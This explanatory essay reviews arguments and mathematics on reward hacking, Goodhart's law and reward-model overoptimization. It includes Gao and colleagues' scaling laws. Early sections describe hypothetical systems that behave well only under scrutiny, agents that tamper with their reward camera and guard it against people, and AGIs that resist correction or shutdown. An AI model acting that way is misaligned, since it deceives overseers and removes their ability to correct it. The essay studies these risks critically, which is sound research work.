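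Ngo and colleagues argue that correcting a proxy can teach a system the wrong lesson. This depends on *situational awareness*, a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. A system with enough of it could behave well wherever it expects scrutiny and exploit the reward elsewhere. They cite a precursor among digital organisms, simple self-copying programs that evolved inside a computer. These organisms came to recognize when researchers were evaluating them, and stopped the unwanted behaviour until the evaluation was over. If supervisors penalize only the misbehaviour they catch, training favours both good conduct and undetected misconduct, and the supervisors can't tell from the scores which one the system has learned.

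This is a better argument than Dung's on premises 4 and 5, but it depends on a longer chain of hypotheses, and Ngo and colleagues describe their own reasoning as pre-formal. They also allow that a system might learn good goals along with bad ones and that the good ones might restrain it, but they doubt that this restraint is reliable. If a system wants to make money, has also learned to be honest, and can invent enough schemes, it will find some that its own notion of honesty permits and ours doesn't. This repeats premise 3, with a learned rule in place of the designers' reward, and raises the same question of whether pursuing its goal would lead the system to the cases where the rule differs from what we want.

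A reviewer suggested to Dung that an AGI might recognize its own goals as inappropriate and revise them, as people sometimes do. Ngo and colleagues' answer is that a capable system may well understand what its designers wanted, but the training algorithm selects the system's goals based on low error and features such as simplicity. Understanding alone gives the system no reason to change its goals. This explains why greater capability needn't improve a system's goals, but it doesn't show that the goals will be bad to begin with.

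### From more skill to human disempowerment

The argument supports conclusions of very different strength, and someone can consistently accept the weaker ones and reject the rest.

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| More capable systems are better at exploiting their proxies | Premises 1 to 3 |
| They exploit them more | Premises 4 and 5 as well |
| People lose more because of it | Also, the cost of exploitation grows faster than the benefit of greater competence |
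| Humanity permanently loses control to AI systems | Also, systems have lasting goals that more power would serve, pursue that power, and succeed despite resistance |

The raters' example shows how the second conclusion can be true and the third false. The jump from the third to the fourth is larger. Dung makes it with the thesis that some things, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any goal (*instrumental convergence*). An AGI with the wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist anyone who tried to correct it or switch it off, and to seem well behaved until it could resist successfully.

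None of this follows from proxy exploitation alone. The boat exploited its score thoroughly but did nothing to stop OpenAI from ending the program. Dung's thin sense of "goal" makes it easy to miss how much he has added. The boat had a goal in that sense, but to resist shutdown for the sake of its goal, a system must be able to represent being switched off, predict what would follow, and plan to prevent it.

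Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne state the additional steps most explicitly, in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a magic box whose screen truthfully displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to a reinforcement learning agent as its reward. The agent's observations fit both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the screen and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera reads. The agent can test them by putting a paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent has learned that it can get more reward by controlling the camera than by improving the world. A long-term planner would then have reason to keep control of the camera permanently, and to use any spare resources to guard it against people who might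 take the paper away.

The box measures the right thing perfectly. The argument needs only that the reward reaches the agent through some physical channel that the agent could interfere with, so no improvement in what designers measure would block it. It rests instead on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent, which in plain language are:

- It forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
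- It weighs the costs and benefits of learning sensibly.
- It isn't strongly predisposed to dismiss the idea that reward is the physical signal.
- It can test that idea cheaply.
- With a wide enough range of actions, it can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out.
- It can probably beat less capable opponents in a contest that is possible to win.

The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the paper, describes the result as a competition for energy that would leave people with none for growing food. In an article for the technology news site The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter wrote that humans would probably not survive if a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind were deployed.

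The AI researcher Alex Turner has argued that reward shapes an agent during training but does not necessarily become the agent's goal. If he is right, an agent could understand that the paper trick would raise its reward and still have no motive to try it. Cohen answers that an agent dropped into one unfamiliar game after another can do well only by working out what produces reward and then doing it. This answer is persuasive for agents that have to learn new tasks from reward as they go, but less so for a model whose training is over.

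The argument also covers fewer systems than its conclusion suggests. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced systems trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. Today's language models learn first by imitating human text and then from rewards, so how far the 2022 argument applies to them presumably depends on how much the reward training changes what they learned by imitation.

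No philosopher seems to have published a reply to Dung's 2023 paper specifically, but some have criticized the inference it shares with other work. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which discusses a later paper of his among others, objects that misalignment would have to mean something much stronger to lead to disempowerment. One candidate is *rapid swamping*, in which a system values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the system's reasons not to disempower people.

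This objection is strong against Dung. He accepts that misalignment comes in degrees, and a chatbot that sometimes gets facts wrong or tells people how to make a Molotov cocktail is not evidence of swamping. The objection is weaker against Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, whose agent cares only about reward, so any gain in reward outweighs the loss to humanity. But they avoid the objection by assuming that the agent has this extreme kind of goal, and Dung would have to show that training produces one. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) replies to a related objection, that a misaligned AGI need not seek extreme power, but still treats the argument for the risk as credible rather than established.

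A similar dispute followed *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne examine how humanity might survive the arrival of very powerful AI. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that they haven't substantiated their claim that such systems will come into destructive conflict with people. In reply, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could deter systems vastly more powerful than itself, and add that they are considering the possibility of failure over thousands of years. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year compounds to about 63 percent over a thousand years. But almost any persistent risk looks serious over a long enough period, so the long timescale gives little support to a forecast about the next few generations of AI systems.

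The final conclusion is also the hardest to check. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives its own chain of premises from a misspecified goal to extinction and takes no position on whether the conclusion is true. To illustrate the step about containment, it describes a powerful robot, known to seek power, whose makers draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. A formal model that left out everything beyond the circle would make the chalk look effective. The paper argues that including the world outside the circle is one of several conditions a model must meet before we can use it to evaluate the argument, and that a model that met them all might be too complicated to analyse.

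## What does the mathematics say about optimizing an imperfect measure?

Dung's argument requires a proxy to go wrong near the top of its ranking. Whether it does depends on the kind of error it contains. For several kinds, researchers have worked out exactly what happens as optimization pressure increases. Depending on the assumptions, performance on the intended goal keeps improving forever, falls back to where it started, or gets as bad as possible.

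Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a measure can stop tracking a goal once someone optimizes it:

- *Regressional.* Anyone who selects for a high score also selects for whatever else raises the score, including luck. A team that drafts basketball players purely by height, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get tall players but not the best ones.
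- *Extremal.* The measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, which makes it a poor guide to damage in the worst storms.
- *Causal.* Somebody acts on the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who changes the marks on students' tests raises their scores without teaching them anything.
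- *Adversarial.* Another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. According to a well-known story, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the money.

The regressional and extremal effects require only selection among things that already exist, while the causal effect requires an intervention that changes them. The heart drugs in the arrhythmia trial look like a causal case, because they suppressed the irregular beats without removing whatever was killing the patients. The boat is closer to an extremal case, because points may well correlate with racing when people play normally, but circling in a lagoon is far from normal play.

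### Noise that only slows the gain

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a model writes many answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with average 0 and variance 1. Each answer's proxy score is its quality plus an error, which is independent of the quality and has the same distribution. If an answer has a proxy score of 4, its quality and error add up to 4. Because they have the same distribution, each contributes half of the score on average, so the answer's expected quality is 2.

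Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both averages are 0, it is:

expected goal value = proxy score × variance of goal ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error)

With an error variance of 3, a score of 4 would predict a quality of only 1. But the fraction stays positive however large the error variance is, so a higher score always predicts a better answer. In the original example, pushing the score from 4 to 6 raises the expected quality from 2 to 3. The gap between score and quality also grows from 2 to 3, so a widening gap doesn't by itself mean that anything is getting worse. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, performance on the intended goal eventually fell, so they concluded that noise of this kind couldn't have been the only problem.

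They mostly blame the extremal effect, and illustrate it with answer length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. In an invented example, let true quality be L − L²/10, where L is the length in hundreds of words. The annotators have seen only answers of 100 to 300 words. Quality rises from 0.9 to 2.1 over that range, and a straight line fits it well. A reward model that has learned the line will keep scoring longer answers higher, but true quality peaks at 2.5 for 500 words, falls to 0 at 1,000 words, and reaches −20 at 2,000. The example has no noise, so the error is entirely systematic, and it is too small to notice between 100 and 300 words.

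This is also why *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal effect as harder to anticipate. Someone who knows the variances can correct for regressional noise by discounting every score, but ordinary answers give little evidence of what happens when answers reach 2,000 words.

### Rare but enormous errors

Independent noise can also cancel the gain if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as the value grows. Financial returns are an example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, selecting for ever higher scores brings the average quality of the selected answers back to the average of all answers.

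To see why, suppose quality is distributed as before, but the error, instead of being normal, is never below 1 and exceeds any larger number x with probability 1/x³. An error above 10 then occurs once in a thousand answers, whereas a quality above 10 occurs about once in 10^23. A very high score is therefore almost certainly due to a large error. Because the error is independent of quality, a large error is no evidence about the answer's quality, which is probably mediocre.

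The table compares the two kinds of error when someone keeps the same share of answers, always those with the highest proxy scores.

| Share of answers kept | Average quality with normal error | Average quality with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2.8% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.11% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.0001% | 3.5 | 0.03 |

Keeping roughly the top tenth works equally well in both cases, so a developer who had never selected more strictly than that couldn't tell which case applied. Stricter selection helps in one case and loses the earlier gain in the other.

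Kwa and colleagues prove a related result about the KL penalty in RLHF. Suppose a policy in this example scores above a million on one in every 100,000 answers and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy score rises by more than 10, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.0003. Nearly all its answers are the same as before, and so is their average quality. When errors are this heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence therefore can't guarantee that a high score reflects good answers.

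Kwa and colleagues say that whether training finds such a policy depends on the dynamics of training. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these once in a hundred answers would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is far less reward for the divergence than in the example above. They could search only a tiny part of the possible text, so this doesn't rule out worse cases. On the other hand, any model with a maximum answer length has a highest possible score, so it never literally reaches the limit in the theorem.

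### When a lost gain becomes harm

In the heavy-tailed example, extreme optimization selects answers that are no better and no worse than answers picked at random, because a huge error is equally likely at any level of quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this a *weak* Goodhart's law and uses *strong* for cases where over-optimizing harms the goal.

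The distinction affects what counts as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a definition should cover only proxies that were initially reasonable, and should set a threshold for the true reward. In its definition, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference is the untrained model, a model whose true reward rises substantially during training and then falls back to its starting level hasn't hacked its reward under this definition.

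Optimization does harm only if the error depends on the quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and works out two cases. In the first, goal and error are both normal and may be correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal value still rises without limit as the proxy score rises, whatever the correlation. The paper calls this outcome *benign* because the top answers keep improving, even though the proxy becomes less correlated with quality among them. The same happens in the earlier example with two variances of 1, where the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 among all answers but only about 0.14 among answers that score above 10.

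If the error varies more than quality does, a strong negative correlation between them can reverse the result. For example, if quality has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point on the proxy predicts a quarter of a point less quality. But this proxy is misleading from the start, so it would not count as reasonable under *Correlated Proxies*. When quality and error are jointly normal, expected quality changes linearly with the proxy score, so the proxy can't work well at first and fail later.

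In Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, selecting answers with very high scores can make quality worse than average. Quality is never below 0 and averages 1, while the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger for worse answers. Suppose that, over all answers, the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². Answers that score above 3 have an average quality of about 1.5, but those that score above 100 average about 0.0001, because nearly all of them are very bad answers with enormous errors. A lighter tail makes this fall steeper, which is the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. This happens because, in this model, a huge error is a stronger sign of a bad answer when the tail is lighter.

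Light tails alone don't make dependent errors safe, as Kwa and colleagues show with a different example. Their proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but adds normal noise with variance 4 to mediocre ones, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is right on average. Yet the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so quality can't keep rising as selection gets stronger. (They give its limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because selection still favours the best of the mediocre answers.) They suspect that some dependence between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, because the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed.

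### A feature that the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a reason to expect harmful dependence. In its model, the world has several features, and people want more of each. The features compete for shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The proxy rewards some of the features but omits at least one, and a robot keeps raising its proxy score until it is as close as it can get to the highest possible score. The first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could trade some of an omitted feature for a rewarded one and score higher.

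Their example is a system that recommends content, and a two-feature version is enough to show the effect. Suppose a website's owners care equally about revenue and its users' well-being, so the total value is revenue plus well-being. Neither can go below 0. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the two numbers can't add up to more than 100. The owners tell the algorithm to maximize revenue and don't mention well-being.

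| Revenue (the proxy) | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first three points of revenue lower well-being by only 1.1 points, so the owners are right to be pleased. The last point of revenue lowers it by 4.4 and leaves them worse off than they were at the start.

Driving the omitted feature to its minimum can still leave the owners better off. If they value revenue three times as much as well-being, the same process raises the total from 15.8 to 30, close to the best possible value of 31.6. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the first theorem doesn't imply a bad outcome, and their second theorem gives conditions that guarantee a loss. Roughly, any sufficiently large change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall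 far enough. The total then eventually falls below any given level, whichever algorithm the robot uses. These conditions tend to hold when each further gain in a feature is worth less to people or requires giving up more of the others.

This fills the gap in premise 2 of Dung's argument by explaining why the proxy's worst errors would be at the top of its ranking. But the explanation applies only where the rewarded and omitted features draw on the same limited resources. For example, an algorithm that raised revenue by cutting the website's electricity bill would not need to affect users' well-being.

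Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small improvements in a proxy improve the total if the robot doesn't waste resources and the proxy rewards the features people currently care about most, relative to the resources those features use. In the example, revenue is such a proxy until it reaches 7.1, where the total peaks. After that, the owners would need a different proxy.

### Exploitable policies and the path of training

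In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for proxies that are safe under any amount of optimization pressure. They call a proxy *hackable* if some policy earns more proxy reward but less true reward than another. If no such pair of policies exists, increasing the proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that decides whether to clean each room in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the designers reward it only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because the kitchen alone can never outweigh a difference in the rewarded rooms. If they reward only the attic, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms but leaves more of the house dirty.

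The proxy that was previously safe becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. When the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns an average of 0.5. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 but does twice as much useful work. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result: if every random policy is available, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two rewards is constant and so gives every policy the same value. This remains true even if we consider only policies that are nearly the best by the proxy. But for any finite set of policies, there is some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

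The theorem shows that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but not that training moves from the better policy to the worse one. Skalse and colleagues explicitly assume nothing about the path of optimization. For example, a robot that starts out idle and learns to clean the attic and the bedroom goes from no clean rooms to two. The half-hearted attic cleaner still makes the proxy hackable, but no harm results. The theorem also sets no minimum on the difference between the two wrongly ranked policies.

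*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, by contrast, models the course of training as a smooth climb in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. It assumes a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Suppose the verifier accepts 50 percent of a model's answers at first and 10 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, so 45 percent of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 60 percent. If 20 percent of those are wrong, 48 percent of all answers are correct, and the model has improved even though it exploits the verifier more than before. If 30 percent are wrong, only 42 percent of all answers are correct, so the model has become worse while its reward has risen. The paper's general condition for harm is that, at some point in training, the loss from wrong answers displacing correct ones exceeds the gain from higher acceptance.

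Two effects determine whether wrong answers become a larger share of accepted answers. The first is a feedback loop, in which training reinforces the wrong answers that the verifier accepts in proportion to how common they already are. The second is how the model generalizes. Learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones may also make accepted errors more or less likely relative to correct answers. When accepted errors are rare, the feedback loop is weak, so generalization determines whether their share grows. If generalization favors correct answers over accepted errors strongly enough, the errors' share shrinks under the same flawed verifier, so even this simple mathematical model includes a benign case. A developer can't tell from the verifier's records which case applies, because the records contain the same information whether the accepted answers are right or wrong.

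### Where capability would enter

None of these results has a variable for the system's capability. To apply them to more capable systems, a forecaster has to decide which of their variables changes with capability, and the prediction depends on that decision.

In the normal case, a more capable model might write answers that vary more in quality. If the variance of quality rises from 1 to 4 while the error stays the same, a score of 4 predicts a quality of 3.2 instead of 2, so the proxy is more trustworthy. On the website, a more capable algorithm might only move further along the same trade-off, which would hurt users, or it might find ways to earn more from the same attention. If it doubled the maximum revenue to 20, the total would end at 20 even with well-being at zero, above the original 11.8. A more capable cleaning robot would have more policies to choose from, so there would be more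 pairs of policies that a proxy could rank wrongly.

Only experiments can show which of these effects is larger in real systems. The table lists what each result predicts when pressure on a fixed proxy rises.

| Result | Main assumptions | What more pressure does to the goal | Does capability appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, regressional formula | Independent, normal error | Raises it, but by less than the proxy | No |
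| Kwa and colleagues, heavy-tailed error | Independent error with a much heavier tail than the goal | Eventually returns it to its average | No |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, normal case | Normal goal and error, possibly correlated, with more variance in the goal | Raises it without limit | No |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi, heavy-tailed case | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger for worse outcomes | Eventually drives it to its minimum | No |
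| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Shared resources, omitted features, complete optimization of the proxy | Drives omitted features down; must lower total value only under further conditions | No |
| Skalse and colleagues | All random policies available; proxy neither constant nor equivalent to the goal | May lower it; no prediction about what training does | Only as the set of available policies |
| *Verifier Errors in RLVR* | Fixed verifier that accepts all correct answers; smooth training | Lowers it when accepted errors displace correct answers faster than acceptance grows | No |

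## What did the scaling laws for reward models find?

Finding out which of these curves a real reward model follows requires optimizing a policy hard against it while repeatedly measuring performance on the intended goal. This is expensive with human judges, because the effects are small and a whole curve requires measurements at many points. In 2022, Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, avoided the expense by using a second reward model in place of the human judges. They were the first to carefully measure how performance on an intended goal changes as a policy is optimized harder against a learned proxy, and much of the later work copies their design.

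### A reward model in place of the annotators

The researchers used a reward model that OpenAI had built for its InstructGPT models, and treated its scores as the truth. This *gold* reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It compared pairs of answers and always marked the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In most experiments the policy was a version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters that had first learned to imitate human-written answers.

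The optimization used only the proxy's scores, while the gold model scored the same answers. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average score to 0 and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, so a gold score of 1 means an improvement of about one standard deviation.

This makes the intended goal easy to measure, but only because the experimenters defined it as the output of another imperfect model. One sample prompt is a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten attempts, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 attempts, it was a confused sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 attempts, it was a description of a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their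 set-up doesn't capture the mismatch between the gold labels and what people want. Their results therefore show how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its training data, and its departure from what people want could be larger.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

The experiments applied optimization pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. The policy stays fixed, so the pressure can only be increased by raising n. The second method, reinforcement learning, updates the policy, so the pressure accumulates over training.

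For both methods they tracked the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the starting policy. Dividing an answer's probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the starting policy gives how many times likelier the answer has become. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over all the answers the optimized policy gives. If every answer it gives has become ten times likelier, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3.

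For best-of-n, the divergence follows from n alone. Suppose an answer outscores a fraction u of everything the policy might write. Choosing the best of n multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹, which is n for the very best answers and almost 0 for poor ones. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives:

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Once n is large, each tenfold increase adds only about 2.3. The formula assumes that the policy can always produce a new answer. If the policy had just ten equally likely answers, best-of-n with thousands of samples would keep picking the same one, and the true divergence could never exceed 2.3. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with the exact divergence for such small sets of answers and finds that the exact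 value levels off. The formula can therefore overstate how far best-of-n has moved a policy on prompts with few possible answers.

### Two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, which they treat as the distance between the optimized policy and the starting one. Two simple formulas fitted their results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
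- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gain and β determines how strongly further optimization counteracts it. The researchers attribute this counteracting effect mostly to the extremal effect.

With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
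| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2.5, and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Most of the gain comes from the first ten samples. The decline is slow: at 60,000 samples, 93 percent of the maximum gain remains, and losing all of it would take 200 billion, more than anyone would draw. With a worse proxy, where β is 0.4, the peak comes at about 12 samples, and the whole gain is gone by 1,400.

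The curve for reinforcement learning falls more gradually. It returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks, whatever the values of α and β. Gao and colleagues note that this formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

In their experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. Later studies also found that size helps. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its scores by writing longer answers, but answer length stayed much steadier with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that larger reward models led to higher gold scores when researchers repeatedly collected new preferences and retrained.

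KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing the optimization pressure applied by reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n for the same gain, and also further before the gold score fell. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers measured optimization by the proxy score instead, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without raising either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot.

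The paper also tested the KL penalty that developers commonly use as a restraint. In these experiments, a penalty made training settle closer to the starting policy, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. The penalty worked like stopping early, so it didn't make the proxy any harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to their training settings, and they used no penalty in their other runs.

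### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n when they had no data beyond 1,000 samples. They then ran an experiment with up to 60,000, and the gold scores followed the curve they had already drawn. This is better evidence that the curve will continue than a good fit alone, because researchers who try several formulas and keep the best one will usually get a good fit, especially if each formula has adjustable coefficients.

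The researchers couldn't have adjusted the formula to fit results that didn't exist yet. Ngo asked Yudkowsky for this kind of risky forecast, and few claims about proxy exploitation have passed such a test. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support because the researchers chose its form after seeing complete runs, though they fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest.

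The successful forecast covers a narrower range than the sample counts suggest. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises d from about 2.4 to 3.2, an increase of only 30 percent, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. Forecasts of the proxy's own scores were less successful. A straight line looked right but fitted badly, and the extrapolations were consistently too low. In practice, developers see only the proxy score, so they can't observe the curve that was predicted better.

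The predictions made in advance also extended a pattern, without a theory of why the curve has that shape. In Yudkowsky's terms, the curve is a level N regularity, and it should hold as long as its causes stay the same. Drawing more samples from the same policy and scoring them with the same proxy doesn't change those causes, but using a more capable policy might.

### Two sizes of policy

Gao and colleagues also briefly tested the effect of policy size. They kept the proxy fixed at 12 million parameters and compared the usual 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimization, which is unsurprising because a weak proxy can do less to improve a policy that already writes well.

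The larger policy didn't overoptimize substantially faster than the smaller one, although the researchers had expected it to. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy score and gold score, which the researchers take as a sign of how much a policy exploits its proxy, was also nearly the same. After the same number of training steps, the larger policy had diverged less from its starting point. A second comparison, with a proxy of 3 billion parameters, gave similar results.

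This is some evidence against the third premise of Dung's argument, that more capable systems are more likely to find behaviour that scores well but serves the goal badly. If a fivefold increase in size made a policy better at finding its proxy's weaknesses, the gap should have widened or the peak should have come earlier.

The paper's tentative explanation treats RLHF as Bayesian inference, which updates prior beliefs on evidence. Here the starting policy is the prior and the reward is the evidence. If training maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty, the ideal result multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Suppose two answers differ by 2 points on the proxy, and the penalty has a weight of 1. Training then multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by e², or about 7.4, whatever the policy's size. On this account, a larger policy imitates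 the people who wrote the demonstrations better, but it doesn't optimize the proxy any harder.

The explanation fits the result, but nobody tested it separately. It also describes the ideal endpoint of training, and a real algorithm may reach that endpoint faster with one policy than with another. Even if the explanation is right, policy size could still matter through the prior. A larger policy may start out more or less likely than a smaller one to write the answers that the proxy overrates, and it would then end up writing more or fewer of them.

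Gao and colleagues pointed out that two sizes can't establish a trend. They also warned that their laws may break down if more capable models begin to manipulate the proxy deliberately, as in the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. They judged that their own models were not capable enough to do this, but thought that future models might be and that the change could be abrupt, so they advised caution in extrapolating the curves.

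### The same hump without a reward model

Some training methods don't use a separate reward model, which might let them avoid the problem. The best known is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers that people have already compared, making the preferred answer likelier relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, on summarizing Reddit posts. The experiments used policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and seven settings for how far each could move from its starting point. As the gold standard, GPT-4 judged whether a policy's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

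The win rate again rose and then fell as the policies moved further away. Many runs did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data and got worse from then on. *RePO* (2025), which introduces another method in this family, also reports a win rate that rises and then falls, again with GPT-4 as the judge.

Rafailov and colleagues use a small example to explain how this can happen when there is no reward model to exploit. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. A policy that splits its answers equally between the first two satisfies DPO's training objective. A policy that always gives the third satisfies it just as well, because the objective depends only on how the first two compare with each other. The proxy here is the set of comparisons itself.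 In real datasets, it covers a tiny share of the possible answers, so training can shift probability towards answers that nobody has evaluated.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the formula for best-of-n, did about as well. So the experiment is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than it is for either formula.

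### Does the gold score always fall?

Several later papers test how general the hump is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) provides some evidence that it isn't an artefact of using one language model to grade another. The paper measures accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. As n rose, standard best-of-n sampling became more accurate and then less accurate, so the decline can't be due to a faulty gold model.

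*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and calls the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. That can't be true of every proxy, since optimizing a proxy with independent, normally distributed error keeps improving the goal indefinitely. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a more precise account for problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. It compares the distributions of proxy scores for correct and incorrect answers, and finds four possible outcomes, including steady improvement and reward hacking. The outcome depends on which group has more of the very highest scores.

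For example, suppose half of a policy's answers are correct. The correct answers' proxy scores are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the incorrect answers' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score above 0.5, about 63 percent are correct, so mild selection helps. Among those above 2, half are correct, so selection no longer helps. Among those above 4, only 6 percent are correct. If the incorrect answers' scores had a standard deviation of 1 instead, 98 percent of the answers above 4 would be correct, and stricter selection would keep helping. The means are the same in both cases, so a proxy can score correct answers higher on average and still fail badly when selection is strict.

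Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask instead how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons raised the gold score, but no clean formula for it. Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also provide a theory in which the true rewards of answers are normally distributed, and no method of using the data can gain more than:

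gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

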